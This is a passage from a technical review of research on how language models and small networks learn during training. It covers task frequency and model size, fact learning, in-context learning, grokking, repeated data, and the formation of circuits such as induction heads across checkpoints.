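Huang and colleagues then pretrained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, using the open OLMo design, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two tasks that the text was very unlikely to contain already. For these tasks, they picked 100 random tokens and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. Each comparison example had two of these tokens, followed by a third that showed whether the first number was smaller than the second. One example read "address analyze pony", where "pony" meant "true". In the addition task, the third token stood for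 the sum of the two numbers, minus 100 if the sum was 100 or more. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, and the researchers kept half of them for testing.

The task's frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned much rarer tasks than smaller models did, and they also answered correctly on pairs they had never seen, so they had not just memorised the examples. At 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, model size affected little besides learning speed, and models with the same loss on ordinary text had about the same loss on the task. At one example per batch, the smaller models fell behind one after another, and their task losses levelled off at different values.

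The gaps mattered here too. Inserting 100 examples every 100 batches gave a higher task loss than inserting one in every batch.

Huang and colleagues also looked for the features that the models used. For the comparison task, they found a single direction in an early layer's residual stream representing a token's place in the hidden order. When they replaced a token's position along this direction with another token's, the model's answer changed as expected in 96% of cases, so the model used this direction to answer. For the addition task, the features were periodic patterns that place numbers around circles, which suits sums that wrap around at 100. Both kinds of feature developed faster in larger models and in models that saw the task more often, and their presence correlated closely with accuracy on the test pairs.

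Finally, Huang and colleagues measured interference in the neurons most involved in the comparison task. They calculated the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the gradient that would best improve the task, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity was almost exactly 0 in the model with 1 billion parameters, with a spread of 0.02, and 0.10 in the model with 20 million, with a spread of 0.09. They count the smaller model's result as interference because the similarity varied widely from batch to batch, which they attribute to random collisions between directions. The positive average by itself would mean that ordinary text was pushing the neurons towards the task. This is the least direct of their results for language models, because they did not reduce the interference in a small model to see whether it would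 then learn the task.

These runs lasted about 50,000 steps, and Huang and colleagues did not test heavily overtrained language models. The flat loss curves suggest a limit set by model size, but only the artificial networks were trained long enough to provide strong evidence of one. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) supports the basic pattern with facts instead of procedures. It describes abrupt thresholds in both model size and the share of factual text in the mixture, and a power law that links model size to how often facts must appear before a model starts to learn them.

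### Learning facts about invented people

Huang's artificial tasks have no features in common, so practice on one never helps with another, but a model can use the same procedure to recall many facts. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How do language models learn facts?*, using biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. A program wrote the biographies by filling in sentence templates, and the tests used templates that the model had never seen for that person. To get a low loss on the attributes, the model therefore had to know about the person, not just remember a particular sentence.

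The models, most with about 44 million parameters, learned in three phases. They first learned how common each attribute value was overall, such as how often each city appeared as a birthplace. The loss then plateaued at the lowest level possible without information about individuals. Finally, the models began to learn where each person was born. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

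While the loss was flat, the attention layers were still changing. To recall a fact, early attention layers collect the parts of a name at its last token, MLP layers look up what the model has stored about that person, and later attention layers move the relevant attribute to the position where the model predicts it. Without this last step, when the model fails to predict "Shanghai", the correction goes mostly to irrelevant words in the sentence and very little reaches the name, so the MLP layers learn slowly.

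Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by transplanting the heads' attention weights, or attention patterns. They saved copies of one model throughout its training, then trained new models from scratch while forcing them to use the attention patterns of a saved copy. Patterns from later in the plateau made the new model learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau removed it. Patterns from very early in training were worse than untrained ones, probably because the saved model was attending to words like "native of" instead of the name at that stage. This is causal evidence that the attention patterns were delaying learning.

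Zucchet and colleagues found that the plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, because the model could learn to recall facts from the people it saw often, then use the same circuit for everyone else. They made the frequency of the kth most common person proportional to k^(−α). The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, for every population size they tried. With greater imbalance, the plateau lengthened again, probably because the model overfitted to a few people.

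After the plateau, an uneven distribution slows learning, because the model has to learn each person separately and the rarest people take longest. The best fixed distribution was therefore more uneven when there were more people to learn or less time to train. Models ended up knowing even more when the distribution changed during training, from a small group of people to the whole population.

Teaching the trained model about new people was much harder. As soon as a model had learned facts about the people in its training data, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people it had never seen. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the trained model on new people, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Fine-tuning on more new people made the loss worse. Mixing in biographies of the original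 people helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial drop.

The attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, so the recall circuit probably survived. Zucchet and colleagues reproduced the collapse in a tiny network with a single MLP and no attention, which suggests that the new facts had overwritten the old ones in the MLP layers. This overwriting resembles the interference in Huang's experiments, except that the old facts never appear again during fine-tuning without a mixture.

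Making a task more frequent in training does not always improve generalisation. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) inserted sentences with two people into Wikipedia text, one of them named twice, and trained models to continue with the other person's name. When 5%, 15% and 30% of the sequences included such a sentence, accuracy reached 100% on names from the inserted sentences, but was 90%, 91% and 76% on names that were not in them. The sentences came from a fixed pool of 4,000, so each one appeared about 16 times at the 5% rate and about 96 times at the 30% rate. The poorer generalisation could therefore come from the repeated sentences, the task's higher frequency, or both.

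### Storing an answer or finding it in the prompt

The distribution of the data can also affect which method a model learns when several would work. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained transformers on sequences of eight labeled images of handwritten characters, followed by one more image to label. Each kind of character, or class, had the same label throughout training, so a model could store the label in its parameters. In "bursty" sequences, where the final character's class had already appeared three times, the model could also copy the label from earlier in the sequence.

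Chan and colleagues tested each method separately. For in-context learning, they used new characters with arbitrary labels, which a model could get right only from earlier examples in the sequence. For storage in the parameters, they used characters from training that did not appear earlier in the sequence.

Raising the share of bursty sequences strengthened in-context learning and weakened storage, as did raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, which made each class rarer. In-context learning needed both bursty sequences and many classes. It was also stronger when a class had several possible labels or when its drawings varied more, even though the variation made the task harder. Recurrent networks, an older design, never learned to use the context when trained on the same data, so the data alone were not enough to produce in-context learning.

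Chan and colleagues found that when all classes were equally common, models became good at either recalling stored labels or using the context, at the expense of the other. When class frequencies followed Zipf's law, as word frequencies roughly do, a single model did both, storing the labels of the ten most common classes and using the context for new ones. Chan and colleagues caution that the best degree of imbalance may depend on the training setup.

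Their runs lasted about 500,000 steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained models for up to 50 million steps and found that in-context learning rose and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. This happened even when every sequence contained the information needed to answer from context. Having more classes, or moderately uneven class frequencies, delayed the decline. Wider models lost the ability more slowly, but deeper models did not reliably do so. A penalty on large parameters seemed to prevent the decline for as long as the runs lasted.

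*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) summarises one possible explanation, which is that looking back is more accurate while the model has seen few examples of a class, and storage becomes more accurate once it has seen enough. This would fit the delay with more classes.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined the change inside a transformer with two attention layers. The model eventually settled on a hybrid method, using its stored knowledge to pick the right label, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the sequence. The heads in the second layer, which had worked as induction heads, kept copying labels forward much as before, but the heads in the first layer switched from attending to the previous position to attending to the current one.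 When the researchers put the final version of the second layer into earlier checkpoints, the model's behaviour stayed almost the same. Finding a head that copies labels forward therefore does not prove that the model is still learning from context.

The two methods also helped each other. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network made little progress, but it learned quickly when given the second layer from a model that had ended up with the hybrid method. Singh and colleagues then found that in-context learning showed no sign of fading when they changed the data so that the earlier example was the same drawing as the final one, instead of another drawing of the same character. This was also true in a larger model with 12 layers.

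*An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) describes the same shift from relying on context to relying on parameters when models classified handwritten characters, but the opposite shift when they predicted points on a sine wave. Some of the 2023 experiments used token representations from a language model, but none of these studies shows in-context learning disappearing from a large model trained on ordinary text. This may be partly because natural language has many rare words.

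### What counts as a task in natural text

In all these experiments, the researchers decide where one task ends and another begins, but natural text has no labels separating tasks. Huang and colleagues used invented tasks because natural ones appear in so many forms that their frequency is hard to measure. They didn't vary task complexity in their language model experiments because it is hard to define for natural tasks. For a rough comparison with skills learned from ordinary text, they counted particular phrasings, such as "it has increased from" followed by a number, which gives only a lower bound on how often a skill appears.

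Addition appears in invoices, textbooks, sports reports and computer code. A model might use one procedure for all of these or learn a separate one for each. If it needs four procedures, each gets only a fraction of the examples, and the utility rule predicts that a model would have to be larger to learn them all. The controlled experiments can't show which happens, because their designers defined the tasks before training began.

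## Experiments on memorising, generalising and repeated text

Huang and colleagues' language models learned a procedure for adding, but a network can also get every training example right by memorising each answer. The number of distinct examples can determine which solution the network keeps.

Most research on this choice uses modular addition, the same kind of wrap-around sum as in Huang's addition task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping around at 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set), its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues, who first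 reported this delayed generalisation, named it grokking.

### The circuit for modular addition

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It places each number at an angle on several circles, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. The embedding turns a and b into sines and cosines at a few frequencies, w_k = 2πk/113. The attention and MLP layers multiply these to get the sine and cosine of w_k(a + b). The output layer then gives each candidate answer c a score of roughly

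$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The main network used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5, because every cosine is 1. An answer that is off by one scores about −2, because most of its cosines are negative. With a single frequency, k = 1, the scores would be 1 and 0.998, so the two answers would be much harder to tell apart.

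Ablations supported this explanation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

Nanda and colleagues then tracked two new measures across the training run. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it stays low as long as the network relies on memorised answers.

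For the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss fell along with training loss, which means the network was memorising. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, training and test losses were flat, but restricted loss started to fall and excluded loss rose as the circuit grew and gradually replaced the memorised answers. Only after that did test loss drop sharply and accuracy jump, as the network removed what remained of the memorised solution.

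These measures can't forecast a jump, because computing them requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a different training setup can also produce a different circuit for the same task. The delay depends on having limited data. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough pairs, the training and test losses fell together.

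### The cost of memorising

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that weight decay can lead a network to give up a solution that already gets every training example right. Weight decay is a common training penalty on the sum of the squares of all the parameters (the squared parameter norm). Two circuits may give the same answers with the same confidence while one needs a smaller norm. Varma and colleagues call that circuit more efficient, and weight decay favours it.

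A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so the capacity it needs grows with the number of distinct examples. A general rule already gets new examples right, so it needs the same capacity however many there are. If, to use invented figures, memorising takes 0.02 units of capacity per example and the rule takes 30 units, the rule needs less capacity once there are more than 1,500 examples.

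| Distinct examples | Cost of memorising | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,500 | 30 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 30 |

The critical dataset size here is 1,500 examples. Below that size, the network should end up memorising however many times it goes through the data, because further passes add no distinct examples. Doubling the weight decay doubles the penalty on both the memorising and the generalising solutions and does not change the threshold.

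Grokking also requires the rule to be slower to learn than memorising, so that the network memorises first. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two ready-made circuits whose strengths could change. When both circuits were equally fast to learn, generalisation was not delayed, and when the rule circuit was the less efficient one, test loss never fell.

They then tested the theory's predictions on real networks. To measure how large a norm memorising requires, they trained networks on random answers, which no rule can predict. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed a larger norm to reach the same confidence. Networks that had learned the general rule did not, although their norms varied a lot between random starts.

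One prediction was that a network could lose a rule it had already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on a small subset of the same pairs. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. Accuracy dropped sharply below a certain subset size, and that size didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay, as predicted. Unlike the collapse that Zucchet and colleagues saw in fine-tuning, ungrokking can't be due to new facts overwriting old ones, because the networks were given no new data.

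Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture. In at least 6 of 200 runs, test accuracy rose late in training but reached only a middling level by the end. This is weaker support, because the theory is also consistent with every network settling on a single circuit.

### Challenges and refinements

Varma and colleagues concede that their explanation is incomplete, because networks sometimes grok without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent itself also tends to produce efficient circuits. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that rounding errors in the softmax can stall learning in networks trained without weight decay.

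In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained networks that normally grokked when the norm had fallen to a particular value. They then trained copies while rescaling the parameters after every step to hold the norm at a fixed multiple of that value. The copies still grokked, but a norm 10% higher roughly doubled the time it took. Grokking at a fixed norm is compatible with the efficiency account, because a more efficient circuit still gives a lower loss when the total norm is fixed. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) argues that the norm matters only through the effective learning rate, which is the size of each update relative to the size of the parameters.

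Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) pose a more direct challenge in *When Data Falls Short*. They trained networks on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 107, less than the 25% they take to be the critical size, and the networks did not generalise within 30,000 steps. Networks that also learned to match the outputs of one that had already grokked addition modulo 113 generalised quickly, even without weight decay and as their norm rose. But this teacher network supplied information that the examples did not, so the result is weak evidence about what happens with examples alone. The 25% threshold may also depend on how long the networks were trained. Some of Varma's runs lasted millions of epochs, and many eventually generalised from between 12% and 16% of the pairs.

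The time a network takes to grok, or generalise after memorising its training data, grows quickly as data become scarce. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found that in small MLPs, 41% more data halved this time, while doubling the network's width shortened it by only about a sixth.

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) compare how fast networks memorise and generalise. They trained small transformers on modular division, and measured how fast the same networks could memorise by training them on random answers. According to their fitted curve, memorising took about 3,100 epochs if the answers filled half of a network's storage capacity, but only about 37 if they filled a tenth. Small networks with enough capacity to memorise the whole training set often generalised without delay, because they learned the rule faster than they could memorise.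 Grokking began at roughly the network size where memorising became faster than learning the rule.

Larger moduli have more pairs, which slows memorising. Song and Ye used results from moduli up to 139 to predict that no network of any size would consistently grok above about 168. None of the sizes they tried did so at 197 or 199. Correct predictions outside the fitted range are good evidence that speed matters too, at least on this task.

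### Repeating a small part of the text

A language model trained on repeated text can also either memorise it or learn patterns that generalise. Web text contains many duplicates, and developers sometimes repeat high-quality sources on purpose. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) tested the effects in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, using models of many sizes, each trained on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiment, 90% of those tokens were text that the model saw only once. The other 10% came from a small sample seen many times, for example 1% of the total seen 10 times, or 0.01% seen 1,000 times. The test text was separate from the training data.

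A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times. Its test loss was about the same as that of a model half its size trained without repetition, even though 90% of its training text was not repeated.

An intermediate number of repeats did the most damage, and that number depended on model size. With about 1,220 repeats, models of 10 million to 100 million parameters performed like models 55% as large, while a model with a billion parameters performed like one 80% as large. With 122 repeats, the damage was greatest at around a billion parameters.

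Hernandez and colleagues explain the peak with rough arithmetic. The 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 on ordinary text, and one half its size has about 2.2. Suppose that memorising the repeated text takes up half the model's capacity but brings the loss on that text to zero. The average training loss is then

$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98$$

This is slightly lower than 2.0, so training favours memorising, although the model gets worse at everything else. Memorising a very small sample takes little capacity, and the model can't memorise a large sample that is repeated only a few times. The damage should therefore be greatest between these extremes, and it did peak at about the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero.

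When repeated text made up 90% of the training data, the test loss in some runs fell, rose and then fell again. This pattern, called double descent, can also appear as models or datasets get larger, so adding data can temporarily make a model worse.

### Damage to copying and induction heads

Hernandez and colleagues also tested whether repeated training data had damaged the models' ability to copy. They used the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times, which a model can predict well just by copying from earlier in the text. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, at the most harmful number of repetitions, some models copied only as well as models a third of their size. On ordinary test text, the same amount of repetition did no more harm than making a model 1.15 times smaller.

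Repeated data also damaged induction heads. The researchers gave the models random sequences of tokens, each repeated once, and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. By this measure, training on 3% repeated data had the same effect, on average, as making the model 1.47 times smaller. The disproportionate damage appeared when repeats made up a small share of the data, but not at every share tested.

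The paragraph mentions the Dursleys several times before the word "unDursleyish". A normal two-layer model gave the token "ley" in that word a probability of 68%, while a model trained on repeated text gave it 0.4%.

This is good evidence that repetition harmed copying, because the researchers controlled the repetition. It is less clear that damaged induction heads were the reason. Hernandez and colleagues could not determine whether the heads had become weaker or other heads were interfering with them, and they did not repair the heads to see whether copying recovered. They repeated whole documents across training. Repetition within a passage is different because it gives a model practice at copying and can speed up the formation of induction heads.

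### Memorised examples as features

A toy model suggests how memorised text could displace more general features. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to compress 10,000 features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. Each example had about ten active features.

With few training examples, the network represented each example as its own direction, and the directions formed a regular polygon. With many thousands of examples, it represented five of the underlying features, arranged in a pentagon, and mostly left out the rest. Test loss peaked at intermediate dataset sizes. On this account, memorising means storing individual examples in superposition, and double descent occurs as the network switches from storing examples to storing features.

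Two outside researchers, Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn, reproduced the main pattern, although Jermyn's networks needed about four times as many examples before they learned general features. Jermyn also found that the networks switched to general features when each feature had appeared about ten times in the data, regardless of weight decay. In another test, one of 30,000 examples appeared five times. The network learned four general features and stored the repeated example in place of the fifth.

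Hernandez and colleagues suspected the same displacement in their language models. But Henighan and colleagues expect their own theory to be too simple, and they did not test it on a language model.

### Repetition in current pretraining

Developers now repeat text partly because good text is scarce, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* reruns the 2022 design by Hernandez's team with newer models of 34 million to 344 million parameters. Repeated tokens again make up 10% of the training data, but the amount of data grows with the model, whereas the 2022 study used the same amount for every model.

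The damage again peaked, at about 1,400 repeats for the smallest model and 155 for the largest. Test loss at the peak was only 1.0% to 4.2% higher than without repetition, but loss falls so slowly with computing power that, for the largest model, this was equivalent to wasting a third of the computation. Extending the fitted trend to 7 billion parameters puts the peak at about 8 repeats, but that is twenty times the size of the largest model tested.

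*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* also reproduces the peak in linear regression, which has no attention heads. A peak in the loss alone therefore does not show that damaged induction heads or memorised examples in superposition are responsible.

Repeating the whole dataset a few times does much less harm. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared repeated passes with training on fresh text. In a second pass, each token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about four or five passes in short training runs, and about ten in the longest. The extra loss from repetition grew almost in proportion to

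$$z = \frac{(R-1)\,N}{U}$$

where R is the number of passes, N the number of parameters and U the number of distinct tokens. If U is fixed, a larger model has a higher z and can tolerate fewer passes. If U grows in step with N, z stays the same. Chai and Xiong use this to explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether repetition hurts larger models more. They also found that concentrating the same number of repeats on fewer samples raised the loss, which is in line with the 2022 result.

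These findings concern pretraining and may not apply to later stages of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on long written-out reasoning can work better with more passes over a smaller dataset than with more data.

The newer pretraining studies measure how much repetition raises loss, but nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 measurements of copying and induction heads on current models. Released models are not an easy substitute for new experiments. The Pythia family includes models trained on the original text and models trained on a version with near-duplicates removed, but the second version was too short for the planned training run. According to *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026), the models trained on it went through the text about 1.45 times, so they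 saw fewer near-duplicates but were trained on some of the remaining text more than once.

### From arithmetic to language models

A model trained on modular addition learns one rule from a few thousand examples that it sees thousands of times, while a language model learns many overlapping skills, mostly from text it sees once or a few times. Varma and colleagues expect efficiency and learning speed to matter in language models too, but they don't expect the same sharp transition. That transition depends on having no intermediate solutions between memorising, which is learned quickly but is inefficient, and a general rule, which is learned slowly but is efficient. Language probably offers many partial solutions. Nearly all language models also rescale their internal activity at each layer. In the experiments by Truong and colleagues, such rescaling changed the effect of the norm, the overall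 size of the parameters, because it no longer determined the size of the output.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) report something similar to grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters that went through its training text roughly once. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. The loss on groups of training passages levelled off well before accuracy improved on related test questions. In between, different passages took increasingly similar routes through the blocks, which could mean that the model was reusing more of its computations.

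The evidence for grokking here is weaker than in the arithmetic networks. Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so each group was bound to show a jump at about that point. They also counted a passage as memorised once its loss was low and stable, but acknowledge that this can happen before the model has read the passage, in which case it is already generalising. The routes show that the model's internal processing changed after the loss had settled, but Li and colleagues did not identify a memorising circuit or a general one that replaced it.

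## What forms inside a model as it reads more text

Li and colleagues could follow OLMoE's internal routes because its developers had published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at many points in training. Researchers can repeat a measurement across a model's checkpoints to see when a behaviour, circuit or feature first appears.

Many of these studies use the Pythia models. As Tigges, Hanna and colleagues explain in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints. The first is the untrained network, the next ten follow steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest come every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Each step processes about 2.1 million tokens, for a total of 300 billion. The training text is public, and the smaller models come in ten versions that started from different random parameters.

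OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, has checkpoints that cover much longer training. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 checkpoints for the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has about a billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens in two stages. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists checkpoints from three stages for the newer OLMo 3. Some of these records start late, such as OLMoE's, whose first published checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, so researchers can't use them to study what formed earlier.

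Checkpoints show the order and timing of changes, but not their cause. Between two late Pythia checkpoints, a model processes another 2.1 billion tokens of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text, any of which could be responsible for a change. Training settings can also change. In the second stage of OLMo 2, for instance, the developers gradually reduce the size of the parameter updates to zero.

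### From word frequencies to longer phrases

An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting how often each word followed the previous n − 1 words in some body of text. With n = 1, it uses only each word's overall frequency, so its best guess after "She drank a cup of" is probably "the". With n = 4, it looks up what usually follows "a cup of" and is more likely to suggest "tea".

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared the predictions of 1,418 checkpoints with predictions based on counts of words and short word sequences in each model's training text. They tested the models on sentences that were not in that text. At first, the models' probabilities followed the frequency of single words. They then came to resemble the predictions of two-word counts, three-word counts and so on up to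 five, while becoming less like the predictions of the shorter counts.

Michaelov and colleagues also predicted each model's probabilities from three quantities: the word's frequency, its five-word count, and how similar its meaning was to the words before it. When frequency had the most influence, these three explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' probabilities. The influence of frequency then fell and that of the five-word count rose, until both levelled off. Even in the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, the three quantities still explained at least half the variation at the end of training.

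The same phases appeared in transformers and in two designs without standard attention, Mamba and RWKV. This suggests that the phases come from the task of predicting the next word rather than from a particular architecture, although the Mamba and RWKV models were small and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens. The order of the phases also fits the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, in which more data lets a model use words further back. But Michaelov and colleagues only tested phrases of up to five words, and a model's predictions can match phrase counts without the model computing those counts.

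The amount of text alone did not determine when models entered each phase. Models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, processed about a quarter as many tokens per step as Pythia and generally entered each phase after fewer steps, so they had seen far less text by that point.

### Sudden improvements under a smooth loss

In Michaud's artificial subtasks, a smooth average loss hid many abrupt improvements. Looking at each token separately helps only partly in ordinary text, because most tokens seem to draw on several skills. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) therefore also split each token's loss by the direction in which the parameters moved, a method they call POLCA.

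Between two checkpoints, the parameters θ change by Δθ. POLCA chooses a set of directions b at right angles to one another and estimates the change in the loss on token x as

$$\Delta L(x) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x)\rangle\,\langle b, \Delta\theta\rangle$$

The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along b, and the second is how far the parameters moved along b. The full method adds a correction for curvature. For example, if the parameters move 0.1 along a direction with slope −3 and 0.2 along another with slope 1, the first movement lowers the token's loss by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.2. The loss falls by only 0.1 overall, which hides most of the improvement along the first direction.

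Kangaslahti and colleagues used the directions in which the overall loss curved most sharply at successive checkpoints. For each direction, they added up the changes over training and grouped tokens whose curves had similar shapes.

The first test of POLCA used a small transformer that added three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions of the answer but did not isolate carrying, since at most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry. With POLCA, the highest share was 97%. The ordinary loss flattened after about 1,000 steps, but 35.5% of the POLCA groups had their sharpest acceleration after that point. None of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

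They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group that they could describe with one or two parts of speech. One group consisted of the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and the loss on it dropped suddenly along one direction while the total loss stayed smooth. Another direction had one group of noun phrases that rename something, as in "Paris, the capital of France", and another of similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. When the loss on one of these groups fell along this direction, the loss on the other tended to rise by a smaller amount.

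The arithmetic result is stronger evidence than the English one because the researchers knew beforehand which tokens involved carrying, whereas they labeled the English groups after looking at them. Their formula finds a point of greatest acceleration on every curve, even gradual ones, so it can show when a change happened but not whether it was abrupt. POLCA needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and Kangaslahti and colleagues have applied it only to small models.

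### The formation of induction heads

POLCA locates a change in the parameters but does not show what the changed parameters compute. The induction head is the best-known case in which researchers identified both the change and the mechanism.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They identified induction heads using repeated random sequences like those Hernandez and colleagues used, and also required that a head's output make the token it attended to more likely. Because the tokens were random, a head could not pass this test by relying on familiar phrases.

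"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning as the average loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the average loss on the 50th. If the loss were 2.8 on the 500th token and 3.2 on the 50th, the score would be −0.4. A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra context.

In every model with more than one layer, this score improved sharply during a short period early in training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss curve had a small bump. One-layer models showed no such improvement, and they cannot build the usual induction circuit, which needs two heads in different layers.

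Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning could have had a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to shift when the heads could form, and the jump shifted with them. Removing the heads from small trained models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Olsson and colleagues rate the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strongly supported only in small models without MLP layers.

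### Stable abilities, changing heads

Tigges and colleagues asked whether other circuits form as predictably. They tested Pythia models on four simple tasks:

- After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John".
- After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it should choose a number above 32.
- After "The keys on the cabinet", it should prefer "are" to "is".
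- After a sentence about Paul, it should prefer "he" to "she".

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers looked for the smallest set of connections between heads and MLP layers that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They replaced the activity on all other connections with activity from a contrasting sentence, such as one in which Mary gave the drink, so that those connections could not contribute to the original answer.

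All but the smallest models learned each task after a similar number of tokens. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models. Heads that copy the correct name appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on the task with John and Mary. On that task, however, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion.

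All the Pythia models process the same number of tokens per step, so "similar token counts" also means similar numbers of parameter updates. The tasks were also easy enough for small models, and results can differ on harder ones. At the first checkpoint tested in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters could both copy a label that had occurred twice in the prompt. The larger model learned to choose a label according to the item's class by 630 billion tokens, while the smaller one never learned this in 4 trillion.

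Individual heads often changed roles after a model had learned a task, but Tigges and colleagues found that the overall procedure stayed the same in the task with John and Mary. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) examined such a change more closely in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, using subject-verb agreement in sentences like "The key to the cabinet is". They studied Pythia's billion-parameter model and all ten versions of the 410-million-parameter one.

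A sentence pair counted as correct only if the model chose the right verb for both singular and plural. At step 512, none of these models got more than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000, the median accuracy of the ten smaller models was 96.9%. The mechanism kept changing long after that. In the billion-parameter model, two attention heads carried the subject's number to the verb early in training, and a different head did this later.

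Yao and colleagues also counted how many neurons at the subject they had to change to shift the model's verb choice substantially. In most runs the number fell after the model had learned the task, but not always steadily. In the billion-parameter model it was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Of the 21 neurons at step 18,000, 20 were also in the set at step 50,000. At the end of training, a circuit of only 18 neurons and one attention head could carry most of the agreement signal.

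### Three models with about a billion active parameters

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared the induction heads of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on any token. Each model had at least three strong induction heads within roughly the first 2.1% of training, by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. OLMoE's heads could have formed earlier, before its first checkpoint.

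The heads in the induction circuit often changed during training. Only about a third of the heads in either the first circuit or the final one were in both. In OLMo, new heads joined and none dropped out, but in Pythia and OLMoE, some of the strongest early heads lost the pattern almost entirely.

Xu used ablation to test whether the lost heads still mattered. In Pythia, removing three of them when they first formed cut accuracy on a copying test by 10.2 percentage points. At the end of training, removing the same heads did no more harm than removing random heads from the same layers. By then they had become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token of a text, whatever that token is.

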